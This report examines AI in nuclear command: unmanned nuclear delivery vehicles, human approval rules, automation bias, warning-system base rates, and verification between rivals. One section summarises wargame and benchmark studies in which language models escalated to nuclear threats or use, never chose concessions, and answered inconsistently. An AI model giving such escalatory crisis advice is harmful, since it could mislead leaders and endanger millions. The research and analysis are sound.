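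However, the argument is hard to test. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, so the insecurity must come from its leaders' fears rather than a shortage of warheads. Outsiders infer those fears partly from the weapons they are trying to explain. Pakistan has good reason to worry about an attack on its nuclear forces but is not known to be building anything like Poseidon. Horowitz and colleagues also mention a different motive. A government that fears a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people can control them.

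Poseidon is also an odd response to the fear that supposedly led Russia to develop it. It can threaten only targets on or near a coast, not inland missile silos or command centres. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect it to add only slightly to Russia's ability to retaliate. William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, thinks much of its value lies in the uncertainty it creates, according to Gazzetta's account of an article in *The Telegraph*.

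Two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, raised the same worry in 2019. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes their argument that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. The US government has not adopted the idea, and it needs such a system less than most countries do because its missile submarines would probably survive an attack.

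### Crewed nuclear bombers and the B-21

American officers have generally wanted people aboard any aircraft that carries nuclear weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a person in the loop on the planned B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. According to an earlier Air Force plan for drones, nuclear strikes might not be feasible without new safeguards, and the service might not consider such missions even then.

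The main reason for keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles is physical custody. A bomber crew can turn back if it loses contact, and it may notice that someone has hacked the aircraft's computers and disconnect them. A drone relies only on its communication links and its programming. Designers can program it to fly home when the link fails, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that such measures don't always work. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran. Iran got a good look at its technology, and might have obtained a nuclear weapon if the drone had been carrying one.

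A crew can stop an attack, but it can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed. In August 2007 an American B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wing, and the crew did not know that the warheads were real.

Drones would also have an advantage in endurance. B-2 crews have flown missions of about 40 hours, while an unmanned aircraft has stayed up for 80. A government could keep nuclear-armed drones in the air during a crisis so that an attack on their bases would not destroy them. Crewed aircraft can stay up much longer if they are refuelled in flight, and two men set the record of 64 days in a small Cessna, beginning in 1958. But after weeks in the air, a crew would probably be too tired to be trusted with a nuclear order.

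The U.S. Air Force announced on 9 July that the B-21 bomber will have two pilots (*Air Force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, 2026). This replaces a plan for one pilot and one weapons officer, which TWZ described in *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. Officials have reportedly said that the aircraft could fly without a crew, but the Air Force is concentrating on two-pilot operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026). The first B-21s should reach their base in South Dakota by 2027, and the Air Force expects them to carry nuclear bombs and nuclear cruise missiles.

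In its July announcement, the U.S. Air Force explained that two pilots best suited the aircraft's missions. It did not mention nuclear control or uncrewed flight, and it did not promise never to fly nuclear weapons without a crew. A later administration could change the crew rule without breaking the announcement's terms.

Russia has shown more interest in removing the crew. In 2012 Anatoly Zhikharev, the commander of its long-range aviation, said Russia was considering a "pilotless" nuclear bomber, according to CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), which opposes the idea. Russian officers were then talking about the 2040s, so his statement is weak evidence of Russian policy.

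### When a person would have to approve

Governments could require a person to approve the deployment of a nuclear-armed unmanned vehicle, or to approve its attack just before it happens. They could also keep nuclear weapons off any unmanned vehicle that can return or patrol.

| Case | Approval at deployment | Approval just before attack | No nuclear weapons on recoverable or patrolling vehicles |
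|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Allowed | Allowed if the launch order counts | Allowed |
| Poseidon sent straight to a port | Allowed | Allowed only if an order can reach it near the port | Allowed |
| Poseidon waiting off a coast | Allowed | Allowed only if an order can reach it there | Forbidden |
| Nuclear-armed drone on patrol | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Effect of losing contact | Attack may go ahead on old orders | No attack | No patrolling weapon to lose, but one-way weapons continue |

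Requiring human approval only at deployment would be a weak safeguard. A leader could send out a drone on Monday with instructions to attack under certain conditions, and software could judge on Thursday that those conditions had been met. A literal reading of the Biden-Xi promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" might permit this, because a human had approved the instructions. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the two countries ban AI from deciding independently whether to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also proposed that they agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Without such a definition, each government could decide for itself when a human must give approval. The Straits Times reported Jiang's proposal in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style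 safeguards for AI risks*.

Requiring approval just before an attack would prevent a weapon from acting on old orders, since it would not strike without a new message. But an enemy could then disarm it by jamming its radio or killing the people who could give approval. A state that built the weapon because it feared that kind of attack would be tempted to program it to strike if it lost contact. Jamming or an ordinary equipment fault could then cause a nuclear explosion.

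A recall system creates a similar problem because the vehicle must be able to receive messages, and an enemy might forge one or use the link to break in. Cutting the link blocks these attacks but makes recall impossible. Better codes and radios ease this trade-off, but underwater vehicles have few good options because seawater blocks most radio signals.

Keeping nuclear weapons off drones that can patrol or return avoids most of these problems, and the United States would give up little by doing so while the B-21 flies with pilots aboard. This goes further than a ban on full autonomy, which NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* considers justified until the technology is better understood. NTI's ban would presumably allow a remotely piloted nuclear bomber because it is not fully autonomous, but that bomber would still have nobody aboard if its communications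 link failed.

Poseidon is the main gap in such a rule. It isn't recoverable, and changing its mission from travelling to New York to patrolling near it may take only a few lines of code. Alberque thinks it could in theory stay at sea for a long time. A limit on the time between launch and explosion would be clearer. A six-hour limit, for example, would allow ballistic missiles and the air-launched cruise missiles that American bombers carry, which fly for about three hours at most. It would exclude all the Poseidon, Burevestnik and Haeil journeys in the earlier table, though it would still allow a Poseidon launched close enough to shore.

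## Does a leader still decide when AI prepares the choices?

A rule that a person must approve a nuclear attack does not ensure that the person really decides. A president who approves the only option on a screen, based on evidence nobody has had time to check, has followed the rule but decided very little. Leaders have always relied on staff to tell them what is happening and what they could do about it, but they can ask an officer how he knows something. Software may not be able to give a useful answer to that question.

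### How software shapes a decision

Suppose that during a crisis a satellite picks up heat from what may be several missile launches. Analysts can't read every report that arrives in the next few minutes, so a program selects the ones that look relevant. If the program leaves out a notice that the other country had scheduled a space launch for that morning, nobody further up the chain of command will know to ask about it.

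The program then attaches a confidence score of, say, 94 percent. That could be the chance that an attack is under way, the share of test cases the software got right, or a measure of how closely the signal resembles a missile's. A president is unlikely to ask which of these very different things the score measures.

The president next receives a list of possible responses. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi suggested that AI could advise a president in a nuclear war that some targets mattered little for the political objective, or that other weapons had already destroyed them. An analyst can check a photograph to see whether a target still exists. Whether it matters depends on the purpose of the war, but a ranked list presents both judgments in the same way. If the list leaves out waiting or calling the other side, as Kimball fears, the president can still think of those options but will have no staff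 work to support them.

Software can also take up time the president needs, because officers may have to work out why two programs disagree. Suppose detection and assessment take eight minutes, gathering the president's advisers takes four, and sending the order and launching takes eight. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves about ten for the decision, close to the usual estimates. A missile from a nearby submarine takes 15 minutes, which leaves none, so the president would have to decide before the assessment was complete or accept that the enemy's missiles would land before the launch.

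Shanahan points out that other nuclear decisions could take days or weeks. In a slow crisis, people have more time to check the software's output, but more AI-processed material can also reach them.

### Shanahan's argument about false confidence

Shanahan thinks the best-known danger, a machine with the authority to launch, is fairly easy to prohibit. He is more worried that AI will make leaders too sure of what they think they know.

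His argument depends on how many systems contribute to a nuclear decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. A small error in one system can become an input to the next. For example, if an image classifier mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher, a language model summarising the day's images would report increased launcher activity, and a planning tool would raise its estimate of the risk of attack. An officer would see three products that agreed, although all of them depended on one photograph. An opponent could also plant the first error, for instance with a faked recording of a political leader.

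Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants governments to trace how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision. Exercises would help, but he warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

This mechanism is plausible, but Shanahan cites no case in which AI misled a nuclear decision-maker, and he concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those of older technology. Disclosure would also become less useful as AI spread, because readers would probably stop looking twice at labels if 19 of every 20 assessments carried one.

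### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Researchers can test how far people defer to software, at least in small decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

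In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the experimenters described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

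It is unclear how much of this was bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. In just the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

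Military training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent versus 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice in the experiment was just as likely to be wrong either way, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. A president told that a warning tool has passed extensive testing could be in the same position if the tests did not resemble a real attack.

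The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is probably inflated. They analysed 516 of the cadets' rounds, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

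People can make the mistake of rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Teaching officers to distrust machines would not have prevented this error.

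These experiments provide little direct evidence about a national leader, who has advisers, more than ten seconds and far more at stake. Horowitz and Kahn deliberately chose a task for fairly junior personnel. The results are better evidence about the officers who screen a warning before a leader hears of it. But the experiments did not test whether people notice a danger when the software raises no alert, as would happen if it wrongly filtered out a real threat.

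### The Patriot shootdowns and Stanislav Petrov

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a mix of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

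The Tornado case shows that trained people can approve a machine's mistake when time is short and their procedures favour speed. A president facing a missile warning would be under some of the same pressures. But the battery's crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and that hesitation could kill them. A president with submarines safely at sea could wait and still retaliate.

People tell the story of Stanislav Petrov to make the opposite point. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The usual explanation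 for the false alarm is sunlight reflected from clouds.

Petrov had no authority over nuclear weapons. His job was to judge the warning and report it. His case therefore supports keeping people in the information stage, which the Biden-Xi sentence does not cover. The case does not show what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the alarm as real.

It is also only one case, and Petrov thought that other officers in his rotation might have raised the alarm. His first reason would have been dangerous if an attacker had known about it, because five missiles could have destroyed the leadership in Moscow. His other two reasons are better guides. He knew how far to trust the satellites, and he checked a different kind of sensor.

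### How often an alarm means an attack

A rough calculation shows why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. These figures are invented, but a system this good would sound excellent.

Over a million days there would be about 10 attacks, and the system would detect 9.9 of them on average. It would also give about 100 false alarms. So

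probability of attack, given an alarm = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9 percent

The system catches nearly every attack, yet about ten of every 11 alarms are false. For the same alarm, a display could accurately show 99 percent, the detection rate, or 9 percent, the chance that the attack is real, which is the figure the president needs. The Patriot crews faced much the same problem. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, so any aircraft they saw was almost certainly friendly.

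The probability that an alarm means a real attack depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If a crisis raised that starting probability to 1 in 1,000 per day, there would be 990 detected attacks for the same 100 false alarms, and an alarm would mean an attack about 91 percent of the time. The starting probability comes from political intelligence and judgments about the other side's intentions, since satellites cannot measure it. Language models could soon be summarising that kind of material.

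If an independent radar with the same error rates also reports an attack on an ordinary day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 percent to 99.9 percent. But if the second warning comes from another tool analysing the same satellite's data, both tools may have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The table assumes that the second tool detects 99 percent of the attacks the first one detects, and varies how often it repeats the first tool's false alarms.

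| Share of the first tool's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% (independent) | 99.9% |

A second tool adds nothing if it repeats all of the first tool's mistakes, and very little if it repeats half of them. But in all five rows, a leader would see the same two systems reporting an attack.

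Running the same program again has the same weakness. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeated runs of one AI model to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The readings will agree closely and all be too high. Using software from two companies may not solve the problem either, if the companies trained it on similar data.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

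Missile-warning software mainly classifies signals, while language models could summarise a crisis and suggest what to do. In the best-known early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now obsolete, but the study prompted more detailed work.

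In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear that the other side would strike first. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

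At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The rules simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a move with a more extreme one. In one game this turned a final warning by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and in another it turned a limited nuclear campaign into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

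Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Against the other models, it was mostly restrained in its four open-ended games and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. A missile warning also comes with a deadline, so a tool that gave cautious advice in a test without one might give very different advice in a real emergency. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

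The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Using nuclear weapons could therefore help a model win, whereas a real leader, who would have to consider the deaths, might not have the same incentive.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that objectives matter more than anything built into the models. In their game, models played two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and let the models describe their moves freely, whereas Payne had his models choose from a menu of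 moves, so they can't say which difference between the studies mattered. If they are right about objectives, an official who writes a tool's instructions months before a crisis may have more influence over its advice than the officer who consults it.

Other games have also produced milder results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. By contrast, all of Payne's games had a winner.

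### Asking models the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models on separate questions instead of long games. Their August study used 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

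In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Two Chinese models were at the extremes: ERNIE chose a nuclear option in 8 percent of its answers and GLM in 23 percent. Almost all the nuclear choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These shares are far below Payne's 95 percent, but Payne counted whole games, in which many turns gave the models many chances to choose a nuclear option.

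The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a tool has a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is run. An official who ran it five times would have a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and could take only that answer to the president. The president could not check the other four answers unless someone had kept a record.

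On average, the models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. But an analyst who used such a model to guess North Korea's next move could not easily tell whether the answer reflected North Korean policy or the way people write about North Korea.

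A smaller check showed that a fixed list of choices can leave out answers the models would otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In these answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. All 14 such answers on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, which was missing from the original choice between cooperating and refusing.

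### What the simulations say about leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games played only by language models as a guide to nuclear war, because such games produce data about the models rather than about people. Wargames exist to study people, whose careers, cultures and fears influence how they play, and who can explain afterwards why they acted as they did.

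They also suggest that the models behave this way because of their training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve, and contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it, while the private discussions in which officials express doubt rarely end up in training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet run an experiment to distinguish it from League and Dawson's.

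Panda and Reddie are right that Payne's results cannot predict what a president would do. The results are still useful for judging AI advice, because a leader's staff would need to know a model's tendencies before relying on it. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark measured whether an experienced leader would accept or reject a model's recommendation. The experiments on people did measure acceptance, but only for aircraft silhouettes. The evidence therefore shows that models can give unstable and sometimes aggressive advice and that people sometimes follow bad advice, but not how often a national leader would do so.

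### What would make approval substantive

A leader needs time to consider the evidence. To check whether the president gets any of the time that AI saves Strategic Command's planners, governments could use exercises to measure the time between the first full briefing and the decision.

The evidence must also include at least one independent source, which shares neither a sensor nor a model with the first. Someone in the conference should be able to tell the president which conclusions would no longer hold if a particular satellite's data were wrong. Firebreaks between warning software and launch systems would not give the president that second source.

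The software should show uncertainty in a form that a tired person can use. A single score of 99 percent is worse than no score if the chance of attack is 9 percent. A better display would give the chance of attack under both peacetime and crisis assumptions, show whether repeated runs of a model disagreed, and list the reports that the software left out. It would take longer to read, which is another reason to protect the leader's time.

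Leaders need practice in rejecting the software's advice. Exercise planners could plant errors in some of its output and leave the rest correct, since a leader who rejected everything would repeat the mistake of the *Vincennes*. Even a leader who caught all ten planted errors in ten exercises could still be missing up to 26 percent of such errors, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Few presidents would take part in ten exercises, so their advisers would have to practise too, and know that they could challenge the software without damaging their careers.

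Finally, a leader must be able to refuse to launch without losing the ability to retaliate. A leader whose missiles all sit in vulnerable silos is under pressure to launch before they are destroyed, and no display can remove that pressure. Submarines at sea ease it because they are harder to find and destroy. An opponent's unmanned vehicle that follows those submarines therefore makes it harder for the leader to refuse, even if all the software in the warning centre works perfectly.

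## Can rival states define and check the boundary?

A promise of human control over nuclear weapons reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. The same is true of an order to keep unmanned vehicles away from an opponent's missile submarines. Rivals would have to agree on what the promise of human control covers and find some way to check whether software complies with it. If a vehicle did something forbidden, they would also have to work out whether it had followed orders or malfunctioned.

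### What counts as a decision

A promise of human control over the nuclear decision is vague, because a state can make it truthfully whether its president must order each launch or its leaders approve launch conditions in advance. "Major military action", Bessent's phrase after the Shenzhen summit, is even vaguer, because an action's size is a poor measure of its consequences. For example, one torpedo can sink a missile submarine, and an exercise with a thousand drones may harm nobody.

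American officials have resisted definitions that centre on control. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation argued that what matters is whether a machine carries out its commander's intentions, and that more manual control doesn't always help with that. A homing missile, for instance, may hit the intended target more reliably than a shell that a person aims. President Trump objects more broadly to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, so he is unlikely to accept an outside body's rules on what American commanders may delegate.

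China wants shared definitions and a say in writing them. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set out priorities for talks with Washington (republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account put a shared definition of "major risk" ahead of any rules on reporting incidents, on the grounds that later coordination would be impossible without it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes the main dispute as one over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the threshold alone.

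The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council one for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term, as World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported. The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if American officials applied the term only to the most advanced models, their version of the agreement would not cover the small program that classifies sounds aboard an undersea vehicle.

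Russia's complaint that international law does not define "meaningful human control" is circular, since the term will have no legal definition unless states agree on one.

Vagueness is useful to all three states. With a precise limit, an opponent would know what a state's forces will not do, and critics at home could measure those forces against it. However, officers need precise limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

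### What an inspector could learn from a vehicle

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, separates what a rival could check about unmanned systems from what it probably could not. A rival can see a surface vessel's position, speed, markings and lights, compare its radio broadcasts with radar, and sometimes see whether it is armed. A rival cannot readily tell whether software or a remote operator is steering, what the vehicle will do if something comes too close, or whether there is a nuclear weapon inside.

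Remote control and autonomy are hard to tell apart because the difference is in the software. In *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, Founders Pledge, a funder of Shugart's project, expects many remotely piloted vehicles to carry autonomous functions that switch on when an enemy jams the link. An inspector could watch an operator steer such a vehicle without learning how it behaves on its own.

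Opening the vehicle and copying its software would give an inspector only limited help. A modern classifier is largely a very long list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal when it will mistake a missile submarine for an attack submarine, so the inspector would have to test it. To be 95 percent confident that the software breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 encounters, the inspector would need to see about 3,000 independent test encounters with no violations, because software that broke the rule once in 1,000 encounters would have about a 5 percent chance of passing that many. The results would not cover conditions that nobody thought to include in the tests, and the owner could install different software the following night.

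A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could show that the software had not changed since the test. But someone would have to calculate it from the vehicle's software just before the vehicle sailed, and trust that there was no second set of instructions on board for wartime.

States have even stronger reasons to keep inspectors out of nuclear command, control and communications. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on selected missiles, but knowing that number does not help anyone stop the missile. An inspector who learned how warning software recognises an attack could help an enemy disguise an attack or fake one. The inspector might also learn which communications links were weakest and how long officers took to respond, which an enemy could use to cut off a second-strike force from its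 leaders.

China is suspicious of verification in general. Tong Zhao, whose work CNAS draws on, finds that Chinese experts tend to think inspections favor the stronger party. Some believe the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. China tends to want trust before inspections, while Western governments usually hope inspections will build it. The United States has its own secrecy rules, including a policy of not discussing whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

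Not knowing how a rival's software works may matter less in a crisis than this section has suggested so far. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. The different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Games may miss modest effects, though, and players who know the crisis is invented have less reason to think about what a rival's software might do.

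### Orders or error

Suppose an American undersea vehicle enters the approaches to a Chinese submarine base, and Washington says that its navigation failed. Beijing has to decide how much that explanation is worth. An apology is cheap, so a government might offer one after 95 percent of genuine errors but also after 60 percent of deliberate intrusions. Withdrawing all its other vehicles from the area within an hour costs more. It might do that after 80 percent of errors and only 10 percent of deliberate intrusions. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the intrusion was deliberate:

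| American response | If Beijing first put the chance at 10% | If Beijing first put the chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 7% | 39% |
| Prompt withdrawal of other vehicles | 1% | 11% |

In a crisis, when suspicion is already high, an explanation alone does little to reduce it. A visible action that a government would be reluctant to take during a real attack is much more persuasive. But the vehicle's owner can take such an action only if it knows about the intrusion, and a submerged vehicle may not report for hours.

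An error can also lead to a deliberate order. In September 2026 CNN reported, citing four sources, that a US intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to Huxiu's retelling, aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have correctly concluded that American commanders ordered it. Inspecting the boats or aircraft would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the information behind the order.

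Rivals may also cause strange behaviour on purpose. CNAS notes that a navy might provoke an unmanned vehicle to learn something about its programming from how it reacts. This is a kind of inspection without consent, and it could lead the vehicle to fire.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Because software is hard to check, most practical proposals concern behaviour that the other side can see. These proposals are known as confidence-building measures, practices such as notification or a hotline that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces. The usual model is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near-collisions between their navies.

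The agreement told ships to stay clear of each other and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. Each side had to announce dangerous activities at sea three to five days in advance. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss them. Neither side had to let inspectors aboard its ships, because a captain could see a launcher turning towards his own ship.

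According to CNAS, collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that Moscow considered its own. In the 1972 negotiations, the Soviet side had wanted a specified minimum distance and the American side had refused, so the agreement left captains to judge what was safe.

The 1972 rules suit unmanned surface vessels fairly well but undersea vehicles badly, because they depend on captains watching each other and neither side can see the other underwater. Later agreements have gaps too. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that some current rules call for round-the-clock lookouts, which a vessel with no crew cannot provide. Founders Pledge reports that a 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters at sea defines military vessels by reference to other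 documents, in a way that seems to leave out unmanned ones.

### A seized glider and a lost drone

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 90 kilometres off the Philippines, while the crew of the survey ship *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. The Americans demanded it back by radio. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call and sailed away with the glider. The Pentagon said markings identified it as US property, while China's defence ministry said its sailors had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping. China returned it five days later.

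The glider's identification and radio link both worked but didn't prevent the seizure. They may have helped with its return, because China could not plausibly keep claiming not to know whose glider it was. The glider was unarmed and collected ordinary scientific data on water temperature and salinity. But temperature and salinity also affect how sound travels underwater, so a government worried about its missile submarines might not consider the glider harmless.

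On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the Pentagon, one of them hit the drone's propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and complained that the drone, with its transponder off, had flown towards an area that Russia had declared restricted because of the war in Ukraine. The two defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. A day later the Pentagon released video from the drone, which showed the fuel dumping and a damaged propeller.

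CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented this collision, because Russia chose to interfere with the drone. The phone call and the absence of deaths may have helped contain the dispute. The video settled some of the disputed facts, but not whether the pilot meant to hit the propeller. Russia's complaint also shows a weakness of notified areas, since a state can announce a zone for safety and then blame anyone who enters it.

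### The tabletop exercise

In 2023 CNAS tested possible measures in a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through an imaginary crisis. Shugart designed it with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands, and the United States was sending an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of unmanned aircraft, ships and small submarines. The organisers divided the participants into groups and asked each how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures the two countries had already adopted.

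The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned systems even if China refused to join, or joined and then cheated, according to Breaking Defense. Shugart argued that Washington would give up little, since it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. Clear American behaviour would also remove one source of confusion, whatever Chinese vehicles did.

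That reasoning is convincing for collisions but less so for a vehicle that waits outside a submarine base, where restraint means giving up a real military advantage. Founders Pledge, which paid for part of the work, lists American policymakers, military officers, AI specialists and academics among the participants, but no Chinese officials. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what American experts would accept than of how Chinese commanders would respond.

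CNAS also accepts that either side might drop the rules in a severe crisis. Its proposals would let either country exempt its unmanned systems from the rules at any time, except for a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. That makes agreement easier, though a country could drop the rules when they are most needed. The nuclear ban is a sensible exception, but CNAS lists the presence of a nuclear weapon among the things a rival probably can't verify.

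### Measures that need no access to the code

| Measure | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notified patrol areas | Whether aircraft and surface vessels stay inside them | Submerged vehicles can leave unseen |
| Distance from nuclear forces | Intrusions near ports and radars | Submarines at sea must stay hidden |
| Identification signals | Lights, markings and broadcasts | A vehicle on a secret mission will switch them off |
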